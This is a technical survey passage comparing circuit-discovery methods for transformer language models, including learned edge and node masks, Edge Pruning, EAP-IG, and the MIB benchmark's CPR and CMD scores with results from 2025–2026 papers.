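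The estimate is unbiased for a single edge. With many edges, it relies on few of them being partly ablated at once, which isn't true early in training. Every $\tilde\theta_k$ starts at 1, so initially $\theta_k=0.73$ and each sample partly ablates about 6,400 edges in GPT-2 small. If every $\theta_k$ were 0.01 or 0.99, it would partly ablate about 320.

### Comparison with hard concrete gates

The example loss $(z-0.6)^2$ is 0.2 lower with the gate open than with it shut. Its slope, $2(z-0.6)$, averages $-0.2$ over uniform values of $z$, exactly equal to that difference in loss. Uniform gradient sampling therefore pushes the gate open on average, whatever the current $\theta$. A hard concrete gate, by contrast, has its lowest average loss, about 0.13, at a location slightly above 1, because its in-between samples give a lower loss than a fully open gate. Without a penalty, training would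 leave it there, with a noise-free value of about 0.8.

Li and Janson believe that hard concrete gates work mainly because their in-between samples roughly imitate this estimator, not because of the $L_0$ penalty. In their experiments, many hard concrete locations were still around zero after 10,000 batches. With uniform gradient sampling, all but a handful of the trainable parameters became strongly positive or negative, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

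Uniform gradient sampling found better circuits than ACDC, EAP and hard concrete masks on IOI and greater-than, at every circuit size and with all four types of ablation. On IOI with interchange ablation, it found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. ACDC needed about twice as many edges to reach a similar divergence, and its best circuit of similar size had about twice the divergence. Li and Janson also ran Edge Pruning in its original test settings, where it did no better than their version of hard concrete edge masks.

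The method takes 600,000 masked runs of the model (10,000 batches of 60 samples each), compared with 96,000 for Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small.

### How mask training fails

Gates get stuck between 0 and 1 when a blend of clean and replacement values scores better than either alone. Uniform gradient sampling addresses this. Straight-through gates, such as those in DiscoGP, also avoid the problem, but their gradients are biased.

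Saturation is the opposite problem, in which a gate reaches one end and stops learning. It affects uniform gradient sampling as well as hard concrete gates. At $\theta_k=0.99$, an edge has a 55% chance of never being partly ablated in a batch of 60, and the slope of the sigmoid shrinks any gradient it gets by a factor of 100. The usual remedies are a moderate starting value, a penalty that starts late, and an optimiser like Adam, which enlarges small gradients. Li and Janson's starting probability of 0.73 leaves room to move in both directions.

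A third failure appears only at the end, when the rounded circuit performs worse than the soft one. One remedy is to search for a threshold, as Edge Pruning does. Learned constants can widen the gap, because a constant trained through a partly open edge adapts to being mixed with the clean value. Li and Janson therefore update a constant only through edges that are fully removed in that sample, and they retrain the constants for each finished circuit before the final test. With any method, papers should report the rounded circuit's score on new prompts.

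Some runs never reach high sparsity because the penalty has to close thousands of edges one by one, which is why Edge Pruning also has node masks. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues gave the node masks a sparsity penalty of their own, after pilot runs on a smaller model had reached higher sparsities that way. Li and Janson build the preference for fewer nodes into the penalty:

$$R(C)=\lambda|C|+\gamma\lambda\sum_v\tfrac12\,n_v\tanh\!\Big(\frac{2c_v}{n_v}\Big).$$

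Here $n_v$ is the number of edges that touch node $v$ in the model, $c_v$ is the number in the circuit, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The extra penalty per edge is highest, at $0.5\lambda$, when a node has almost no edges left, and falls to $0.035\lambda$ when the node has kept them all.

ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests edges. Mask training adjusts all edges together, but chance can still determine which of several equivalent circuits it finds. On the OR gate, opening $x$'s edge helps only when $y$'s edge is shut, which happens with probability $1-\theta_y$. Suppose a wrong output adds 1 to the loss and an open edge adds 0.1. Both edges' probabilities of being open rise towards 0.9, where opening an edge reduces the expected loss from wrong outputs by exactly the 0.1 it adds. If sampling noise then moves them to 0.91 and 0.89, the larger one keeps rising and the smaller one falls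 to zero. Uniform gradient sampling therefore keeps one edge, whereas plain masks would stop at 0.5 each, but a different seed could keep the other edge.

Random starting values make the result depend even more on chance. When Li and Janson tried them, the circuits stayed too close to their starting points and were worse, so they start all edges at the same value. DiscoGP's completeness loss addresses the OR gate problem more directly.

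### Three ways to set the sparsity

The simplest way to control sparsity is a fixed penalty weight. Li and Janson's penalty adds $\lambda$ to the training objective for each edge in the circuit, so training should keep an edge if removing it would raise the loss by more than $\lambda$. ACDC's threshold $\tau$ has the same meaning, although ACDC usually needs a larger value for a circuit of the same size. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ and finds out the circuit's size only after training.

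A scheduled weight on the sparsity penalty changes during the run. In subnetwork probing, for example, it starts at zero and rises later. The circuit's final size is still unknown in advance.

The third way is to set a target sparsity and let training find the price. Edge Pruning does this by adding a Lagrangian term to the KL divergence:

$$L_s=\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ the target. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it. The slope of $L_s$ with respect to $\lambda_1$ is $t-s$, so $\lambda_1$ grows while the sparsity is below the target and shrinks when it is above. The slope with respect to $\lambda_2$ is $(t-s)^2$, which is never negative, so $\lambda_2$ only grows.

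The linear term keeps the sparsity from settling below its target. Suppose the KL divergence rises by 0.02 for each extra percentage point of sparsity, a slope of 2. With $\lambda_1=0$ and $\lambda_2=10$, the masks stop changing when the penalty's slope matches this, at $2\times10\times(t-s)=2$, which leaves the sparsity ten points below the target. If $\lambda_1$ grows to 2, the linear term matches the slope by itself and the gap can close. Bhaskar and colleagues add that the linear term lets the sparsity overshoot the target, which keeps it from trailing by a constant amount as the target rises.

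Edge Pruning's target sparsity rises during training and can end above 1, even though no circuit can remove more than all the edges. Bhaskar and colleagues found that runs usually end slightly below the target, so a target of 0.99 might give a sparsity well below 0.99. With a final target of 1.1, the gap between target and actual sparsity is always at least 0.1 once the target stops rising, and the multipliers keep growing until training ends. In the GPT-2 runs, a target rising to 1.1 passes 1 at about step 2,270 of 3,000, and after that only the KL divergence keeps edges open.

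"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" used edge sparsity targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B. A target above 1 no longer specifies the circuit's size and acts as another setting for the strength of the penalty. The number of steps then matters too, because a longer run gives the multipliers more time to grow.

### Tracing the curve and reading it

A single circuit's size and KL divergence are weak evidence about whether a smaller circuit would have done as well. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different penalty weights or sparsity targets, round the masks each time, and measure the KL divergence on new prompts. Plotting divergence against the number of edges gives a sparsity–faithfulness curve. Dropping every circuit that is both larger and less faithful than another leaves the Pareto frontier.

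A plot of divergence against edge count lets us compare two methods at equal size or at equal divergence. Li and Janson's method had half as many edges as ACDC at equal divergence, and half the divergence at equal size. All the circuits must use the same ablation, because learned constants lower the divergence at every size. Reference levels also help in reading the plot, such as the divergence of 0.69 for guessing between two names.

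Individual points seem fairly reproducible, since sparsity and KL divergence hardly varied across the 12 seeds that Bhaskar and colleagues tried for each task. Each point requires its own training run. On GPT-2 small, ten points take about an hour with the node-pruning method of Haider and colleagues and over seven hours with Edge Pruning.

Haider and colleagues varied their penalty weight $\lambda$ and measured how accuracy, KL divergence and the share of parameters removed changed. On GPT-2, performance stayed stable on all three tasks up to $\lambda=0.975$ and then fell sharply. On Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about one billion parameters, the drop came at about 0.85. They chose values of $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 0.95 for their main experiments.

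Their loss multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$ and the task terms by $1-\lambda$, so what matters is the ratio $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$:

| $\lambda$ | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty relative to task terms | 2.3 | 5.7 | 19 | 39 | 99 |

The small step from 0.975 to 0.99 on the axis multiplies the penalty by 2.5, so part of the abruptness comes from the scale. In the same table, GPT-2 tolerated a penalty about seven times as large as the Llama model did. Because Haider and colleagues rescale the penalty for each type of component, neither value carries over to another method.

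A sudden drop can also come from using a fixed penalty per edge. Suppose the best circuits with 100, 60 and 20 edges have KL divergences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per edge, their total losses are $0.1+100\lambda$, $0.5+60\lambda$ and $0.6+20\lambda$. The 60-edge circuit has a lower loss than the 100-edge one only if $\lambda$ is above 0.01, and a lower loss than the 20-edge one only if $\lambda$ is below 0.0025, so no value of $\lambda$ selects it. As $\lambda$ passes 0.00625, the best circuit changes from 100 edges to 20, and the divergence jumps from 0.1 to 0.6. A sparsity target can aim for the circuits in between, which is a reason to check a sudden drop in a penalty sweep with a few runs at fixed sizes.

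The last stable point before performance drops sharply is the smallest working circuit that training found under the chosen ablation and objective. That circuit may still be incomplete, because training can remove a backup route long before performance drops.

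## 2025 and 2026: shared benchmarks

Until 2025, each group that proposed a circuit-finding method also chose the prompts, the ablation and the score for testing it. ACDC's IOI circuits could therefore score fairly well in one paper and very poorly in another. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods under the same conditions. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for locating a single variable inside a model's vectors.

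The circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. All four models do IOI. All except GPT-2 also answer multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" Gemma and Llama answer grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). Llama also answers a harder set of ARC questions and adds and subtracts numbers of up to two digits. With addition and subtraction counted separately, that makes 12 combinations of model and task.

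The benchmark pairs every prompt with a fixed corrupted version and always tests a circuit by interchange ablation with that version. Official scores come from a private test set, which for IOI contains names that do not appear in the public training and test prompts.

### One curve, two scores

A method submits a score for every edge. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of edges, then the top 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and measures how much of the model's behaviour each circuit recovers:

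$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge ablated, so $f$ is 1 when the circuit matches the full model.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against the share of edges kept. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1. A high CPR means that the circuits do the task well, while a CMD near 0 means that they behave like the model. Here is an invented curve:

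| Edges kept | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness $f$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Between 10% and 20%, $f$ averages 1.3 over a width of 0.1, which adds 0.13 to the CPR. Its distance from 1 averages 0.3 over the same width, which adds 0.03 to the CMD. The nine strips add up to a CPR of 1.07 and a CMD of 0.09.

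The strips below 2% contribute only 0.009 to that CMD because they are so narrow. A ranking that recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards would have a nearly perfect CMD of 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, more than the 390 in the IOI circuit highlighted in the Edge Pruning paper. MIB scores therefore give little information about circuits of the size that papers on masks usually report. Random rankings recover almost nothing until every edge is restored, so they get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

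Mueller and colleagues build circuits differently for the two metrics. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest scores, so edges that hurt performance rank last. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

### Uniform gradient sampling beside the gradient methods

The only mask method among MIB's original baselines is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), from the work on optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues trained it with interchange ablation and a single penalty weight, 0.001, which they chose on validation data. They scored each edge by its final probability of being in the circuit. They could run UGS on only three of the combinations, because on the larger models it needed more than 80 GB of graphics memory even with one prompt at a time.

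The table shows results on the public test set for these three. In the node-level rows, the methods score single neurons, and each neuron counts as a fraction of all its component's outgoing edges. The table includes two versions of EAP-IG. The original blends the inputs, and the other blends the activations separately at each layer, which takes more runs.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2, IOI | CMD, Qwen, IOI | CMD, Qwen, multiple choice | CPR, GPT-2, IOI | CPR, Qwen, IOI | CPR, Qwen, multiple choice |
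|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Activation patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Node-level attribution | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
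| Node-level attribution with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

On IOI, the learned mask's CMD is within 0.02 of the best. On multiple choice, its CMD is 0.15 worse than EAP-IG's. Its CPR on multiple choice is the highest in the column, but only by 0.01, and its CPR on IOI is far below EAP-IG's. Mueller and colleagues expected the low CPR, because training rewards the mask for preserving the model's behaviour but not for leaving out harmful components.

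On multiple choice, UGS's circuits prefer the right answer more strongly than the model does. UGS's probabilities are never negative, so the same circuits determine both its CPR and its CMD. The CPR of 1.17 means that the curve lies on average 0.17 above 1. The CMD, which is the curve's average distance from 1, is 0.20, so almost all of that distance is overshoot. The task has only 110 training prompts, which may be too few to train a mask over so many edges.

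Activation patching exactly measures the effect of removing each edge, yet it does badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because the method is slow, and add that testing edges one at a time misses interactions between them. Missed interactions can't be the whole explanation, since UGS removes many edges at once and doesn't come first either.

### Which replacement values the search used

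All the results above come from searches that used interchange ablation. Mueller and colleagues also ran EAP with average values and with learned constants as replacements, then tested all the circuits with interchange ablation. The last column shows a separate test on a model whose circuit is known, where higher is better.

| Replacement values during the search | CMD, GPT-2, IOI | CMD, Qwen, IOI | CMD, Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUROC) |
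|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Learned constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Interchange ablation has an advantage in the CMD columns because the test uses the same ablation. It comes last on the known circuit, where the score only compares lists of edges.

MIB isn't a fair test of optimal ablation. Li and Janson train the constants together with the masks, but Mueller and colleagues found this impractical and fitted the constants beforehand, for EAP only. They therefore report no results for masks trained with optimal ablation, and they scored no circuits under optimal ablation.

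### A trained model with a known circuit

The compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues used have known circuits, but their weights look very different from those of a trained model. Semi-synthetic models have known circuits and trained weights. Researchers write down a circuit and then train an ordinary transformer to implement it. During training, they replace a component's value on one input with its value on another, and penalise the model if its output doesn't change as it would in the written circuit, or if it changes when the component is outside the circuit. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, is a collection of such models.

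Mueller and colleagues trained a model in the same way to do a simplified version of IOI. The model has six layers of four heads each, and training took 70 hours on one H100. The formula that gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small gives 1,108 for this model, so the smallest circuit on MIB's scale has a single edge. They ranked the edges with each method and computed the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) against the true list of circuit edges.

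The activation version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, UGS 0.74, EAP 0.73, and the input version of EAP-IG 0.71. Node-level attribution scored 0.30 and activation patching 0.28, both well below the 0.44 of random rankings. Too little data would move a score towards the random one, so something systematic must have made activation patching rank the true edges low, but Mueller and colleagues don't say what it was. Because the test used one small model and random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, the 0.07 lead of the activation version of EAP-IG over UGS, the learned mask, is weak evidence that it is the better method.

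*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) runs a broader test of this kind that includes two variants of subnetwork probing. It computes AUROC at MIB's ten circuit sizes on 16 held-out model-task pairs with known circuits, and chooses each method's settings on 25 other pairs. Using separate pairs matters a great deal for masks, because tuning the penalty weight on the test circuit would use the answer the method is supposed to find.

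### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. A team could upload either one score per edge or nine circuits, one for each of the benchmark's circuit sizes below 100%, with each edge marked as in or out.

*Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) had the strongest CMD results and used no learned mask. Its method starts from EAP-IG, recomputes the edge scores on many random resamples of the training prompts, and drops edges whose scores keep changing sign. It then fills a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the most positive scores, and the rest with those that have the largest absolute scores. It also replaces greedy circuit construction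 with integer linear programming, which looks for the best connected set of edges as a whole. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen, but on multiple choice it was 0.45 for Llama, where plain EAP-IG had 0.14 or less.

Mondorf and colleagues had the highest CPR and were the only team to use a learned mask. They used the version of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. They ranked each layer's EAP-IG scores by size and turned the ranks into starting locations for the gates, with 5% to 10% of edges open on average. A mask value has no sign, so after training they took the signs either from EAP-IG or from the gradient of a score with respect to the mask.

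They also averaged methods. The first average combined EAP with both versions of EAP-IG, and the second added the learned mask. These are their average scores over the three combinations on the private test set:

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 1.83 |

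Averaging the gradient methods with each other added nothing, but averaging them with the learned mask raised the mask's CPR by another 0.08. None of this brought the circuits closer to the model. The mask's lead over EAP-IG in CPR also came partly from tuning, because Mondorf and colleagues tuned their masks to minimize CMD minus CPR, which rewards overshoot.

The CMD of 0.03 in the first row seems to belong to a different method. The three numbers it is based on are identical to MIB's private-set results for the activation version of EAP-IG, while the input version averaged 0.04. Arad and colleagues also list MIB's public-set baselines beside the entries' private-set results. A difference of 0.01 on this benchmark means little.

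The third team's method scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, it did well for GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but badly for Qwen, with 0.57.

### Relevance propagation in place of gradients

Gradients poorly predict the effect of ablating a component where the model's functions are curved. Llama's MLP blocks use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, which has zero gradient at $x=-1.278$, where its output is −0.278. Setting the input to zero would raise the output by 0.278, but EAP predicts no change. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaces such gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back through a network. For this function, the coefficient is $\sigma(x)$, held constant at 0.218. Multiplying it by the input change of 1.278 gives 0.278, the exact change in output.

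RelP treats attention patterns and the scale factors in normalisation layers as constants. It takes the same amount of computation as EAP. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects of ablation, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. They compared it only with other attribution methods, not with masks. The result still sets a higher standard for masks, because RelP needs one backward pass, while EAP-IG needs several and mask training needs thousands.

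### Ranking edges with a mask trained for one size

MIB scores a ranking of edges at ten circuit sizes, whereas UGS, Edge Pruning and most other mask methods train for one size at a time. UGS drives nearly all of its probabilities close to 0 or 1, which suits a single circuit but leaves little information for ranking edges. If training keeps 2% of the edges, for example, the benchmark builds the 0.5% circuit from the quarter of these with the highest probabilities, perhaps choosing 0.999 over 0.998. To build the 10% circuit, it adds edges whose probabilities are all nearly zero. These small differences are weak evidence of importance, because a gate's probability barely changes in training once it is close to 0 or 1.

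Under the competition rules, a team can avoid this problem by training nine masks and uploading nine circuits. Separate masks could even do better than a ranking. Suppose component A alone recovers half of a behaviour, while B and C recover all of it together and nothing separately. The best circuit of size one is A, and the best of size two is B and C. No ranking can give both, because its circuit of size two always contains its circuit of size one.

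In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained two older kinds of mask, one with an annealed sigmoid and one with hard concrete gates, at many sparsities, and used the mask that fitted each of MIB's sizes. This did better than ranking components by a single mask, but it did worse than their own method and took about 50 times as much compute. Training for a single size therefore explains only part of the older masks' deficit. The masks for different sizes were nearly nested, so a ranking loses less than the example with A, B and C suggests.

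### A mask trained for every size

Arora and colleagues' own method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns a ranking directly. Each component has a trainable score $S_i$. At every step, the method draws a random budget $k$, anywhere from one component to all but one, and sets the masks to

$$m_i=\sigma(S_i+c_k),$$

where it chooses $c_k$ so that the masks add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of one, $c_k$ is −1.11 and the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of two, $c_k$ is 1.11 and the masks are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each mask grows with the budget and their order never changes, so one set of scores has to serve all sizes. The components blend their clean and corrupted values in these proportions, and training maximises the logit difference.

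The method needs no sparsity penalty and no random gates. Arora and colleagues show that if training stops after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores equal those of integrated gradients on average. The later steps distinguish the two methods. Most of the disagreement with weaker gradient methods is over MLP blocks rather than attention heads, as one would expect from the RelP results.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the edge-level version was first on the official MIB leaderboard, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination, by 46% to 343%. (The leaderboard also has a column that squashes each score with a sigmoid before averaging. A CPR of 5.6 becomes 0.996 there, and 1.95 becomes 0.875.)

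This CPR means that the circuits' logit difference is on average more than five times the model's. Their CMD, the area between the same curve and the line at 1, is therefore at least 4.6, compared with about 0.73 for random rankings. Arora and colleagues criticise CPR themselves, because overshoot at some sizes can hide failure at others and because large circuits dominate the area. They propose a score called compactness, which measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives equal weight to each doubling of the circuit's size. Their method scores higher than integrated gradients on compactness or slightly lower, depending on the type of component.

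### How the choice of score decides the winner

A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared Matryoshka Attribution with another learned ranking, JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner also trains one number per component, but it uses Gumbel noise to draw sets of a specified size and corrupts the chosen components instead of all the others. Training favours sets whose corruption damages the behaviour. The sets shrink during training, so components that matter only in combination can be found early. The method can also hold later components at their clean values, so that a backup can't take over when the main component is corrupted.

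Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on MIB's 12 combinations, with attention heads, MLP blocks and the input as components. They summed 1 − CMD over the combinations, so a perfect score would be 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and the released Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0, which correspond to average CMDs of 0.24 and 0.92. Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot.

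It also scored higher on a third measure of faithfulness, which weights sizes logarithmically and caps $f$ at 1, so overshoot doesn't help. Its circuits therefore recover the behaviour at small sizes, and $f$ passes 1 at larger ones. JuntaLearner did better on tests that remove the circuit, including one that subtracts the damage to other tasks.

Part of this follows from what each method trains on. Faithfulness is measured by corrupting everything outside the circuit, while the removal tests corrupt the circuit itself. A Matryoshka mask trained to match the model's logit difference or output distribution might have a much lower CMD, but neither group reports one.

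Learned masks now lead MIB on CPR by almost a factor of three, but gradient methods are still slightly ahead on CMD. The input version of EAP-IG has an average CMD of 0.07 over the benchmark's edge circuits, including those for Llama. UGS matched it on IOI, fell well behind on multiple choice and couldn't run on the larger models. JuntaLearner's 0.24 isn't directly comparable, because its circuits are made of whole components, which are a coarser unit than edges. Among the edge circuits in the MIB paper and the shared task, no learned-mask method beat the better version of EAP-IG on CMD by more than 0.01.

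Exact patching remains competitive with learned masks when there is enough compute to run it. On 15 other combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of corrupting each one alone. On the logarithmic score, this ranking got 0.64 for removal and 0.59 for faithfulness, compared with 0.65 and 0.59 for JuntaLearner with one configuration per model. The learned ranking's clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head took 97 minutes.

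## 2025 and 2026: larger models and smaller units

Uniform gradient sampling ran out of graphics memory on most of MIB's models. Memory is the usual obstacle to training masks on a large model, whereas for ACDC the first obstacle is running time.

### How the cost grows with the model

ACDC's running time grows with the number of edges. In the timing test by Bhaskar and colleagues, it took about 0.6 seconds per edge on GPT-2 small. CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many edges, so the same search would take 26 days even if the larger model ran just as fast. (Haider and colleagues write that the number of runs grows with the square of the number of edges, but ACDC tests each edge only once.)

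EAP needs three passes per prompt regardless of the number of edges, and mask training takes a fixed number of steps. But each training step has to store activations for the backward pass, and edge masks multiply their number. Normally, all 40 heads in a layer of CodeLlama-13B read the same vector. With edge masks, each head's query, key and value have separate inputs, so there are 4,841 inputs per token instead of 81. Each input is a vector of 5,120 two-byte numbers, so a 64-token prompt needs about 3 GB for these inputs alone. Even with 32 GPUs, Bhaskar and colleagues recomputed some activations during the backward pass to avoid storing them.

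Masks on nodes avoid this problem, because the model can keep its single running total.

### Gates on blocks, heads and neurons

The node-pruning method of Haider and colleagues uses the saved memory to mask much smaller units. In each layer of GPT-2 small, it has one gate for the attention block, one for the MLP block, and one for each of the 12 heads, 768 attention neurons (64 per head), 3,072 hidden MLP neurons and 768 MLP outputs. That makes 55,464 gates in 12 layers, one fewer than the number of trainable values the paper reports. Masking all the connections between units this small would take more than a billion gates.

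Training runs a clean and a corrupted stream side by side, and only the clean stream has masks. The gates are nested, so a hidden neuron's signal passes through its own gate and then through its block's gate. If both are at 0.5, a quarter of the clean signal gets through.

After the final rounding, a consistency rule shuts every gate inside a closed unit. Without this rule, a circuit could include hundreds of neurons in an MLP block that is switched off.

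Because there are 12 block gates and 36,864 gates for hidden neurons, Haider and colleagues rescale the sparsity penalty within each type of unit. Closing one MLP block's gate then lowers the penalty about as much as closing 3,072 neuron gates.

The table shows the percentage of units removed from GPT-2 small, with Edge Pruning for comparison.

| Task | Method | Heads | MLP blocks | Attention neurons | Hidden MLP neurons | MLP outputs |
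|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Node pruning | 76.4 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 59.9 |
| | Edge Pruning | 43.1 | 0 | 43.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pronouns | Node pruning | 77.8 | 75.0 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 86.3 |
| | Edge Pruning | 72.2 | 0 | 72.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Greater-than | Node pruning | 93.8 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 83.7 |
| | Edge Pruning | 75.0 | 0 | 75.0 | 0 | 0 |

Edge Pruning's zeros occur because it cuts connections between whole components, so an MLP block with a single remaining edge counts as keeping all its neurons. Comparing the number of heads kept is fairer. On IOI, node pruning keeps 34 of the 144 heads and Edge Pruning keeps 82, while the hand-found circuit has 26.

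The smaller circuits match the model less closely on IOI and pronouns, where their KL divergence is several times Edge Pruning's. On greater-than, the two divergences are almost equal, at 0.048 and 0.044, and node pruning needs only nine heads.

The IOI circuit also omits two of the four S-inhibition heads that researchers had found by hand, because node pruning switches off the whole attention block in layer 8. The circuit still nearly always picks the right name, so either other parts do the same job or the circuit solves the task differently from the model. Closing a block gate removes 12 heads at once, which may make it too easy to discard a block in which only two heads matter.

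Haider and colleagues find that the IOI and greater-than circuits each keep six of the 12 MLP blocks, but the greater-than circuit keeps about a third as many hidden neurons within its blocks. These counts don't support their conclusion that IOI needs most of the MLP blocks and that greater-than can do without most of them.

### Llama 3.1-8B on one graphics card

Haider and colleagues then ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU. The IOI circuit keeps 92 of the model's 1,024 heads and 23 of its 32 MLP blocks, and the pronoun circuit keeps 56 heads and 19 blocks. They ran no other method on the Llama models because of the computation required, so these runs don't show whether another method would have found better circuits.

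They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B and concluded that a larger model has more redundancy and doesn't need a denser circuit. This is true of attention, since the share of heads removed on IOI rises from 88.7% to 91.0%. But the share of MLP outputs removed falls from 76.5% to 65.1%, and the number of heads in the circuit grows from 58 to 92.

On the one-billion-parameter model, five runs with different random seeds kept largely the same heads. Haider and colleagues examined the surviving heads with direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head's output raises or lowers the scores of the two names through its direct path to the final layer. Some heads attend to the right name and raise its score, as name-mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Haider and colleagues call heads that lower the repeated name's score "S-inhibitors". But the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by steering the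 name-mover heads away from the repeated name, which direct logit attribution doesn't measure. The paper also describes two last-layer heads inconsistently, saying in one section that they attend to the repeated name and in another that they attend to the right name, so the match between the two models is less certain than Haider and colleagues suggest.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, the greater-than circuit has attention in only four layers and keeps all 25 heads in each. Its KL divergence from the full model is just 0.0047. Haider and colleagues take this as a sign that the computation is highly localised. However, the head gates removed no heads, so the block gates did all of this pruning. Since the circuit matches the model so well, it could probably lose many of its 100 heads under a stronger penalty.

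### Time and memory compared

Haider and colleagues report these costs for four methods:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 | 6.3 |
| EAP | 21 | 72.8 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 | 33.4 |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 | 17.6 |

EAP's reported memory use comes from running the whole dataset in one batch. If the batch held 200 prompts, as in the IOI training set, each prompt took about 0.36 GB. EAP adds up its scores over prompts, so batches of ten would give the same result and need about 4 GB. EAP therefore takes the least time and memory of the methods compared, though its circuits are less faithful.

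The times may come from different hardware. The 21 seconds for EAP and 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning exactly match the figures Bhaskar and colleagues published for 200 IOI prompts on an H100. Haider and colleagues used an A100, which is older and slower, with an H100 for baselines that needed more memory. If they timed their own method on the A100, its advantage over Edge Pruning on equal hardware would be larger than the table shows. Gu and colleagues measured only 4 seconds for EAP on an H100, so the implementation also affects the times.

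Node pruning is faster than Edge Pruning mostly because each step takes less time, about 0.1 seconds compared with 0.9. Node pruning takes slightly more steps, since 500 passes through 200 prompts in batches of 32 make about 3,500.

DiscoGP needs about half the memory of Edge Pruning because it replaces missing values with zeros and has no corrupted stream to store.

### What a mask on nodes leaves out

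A node mask shows which units a task needs but not which of them exchange information. Haider and colleagues list this as the method's main limitation. If every pair of surviving components in the IOI circuit is connected, the circuit has about 2,000 edges, more than the 1,700 that Edge Pruning finds for the same task.

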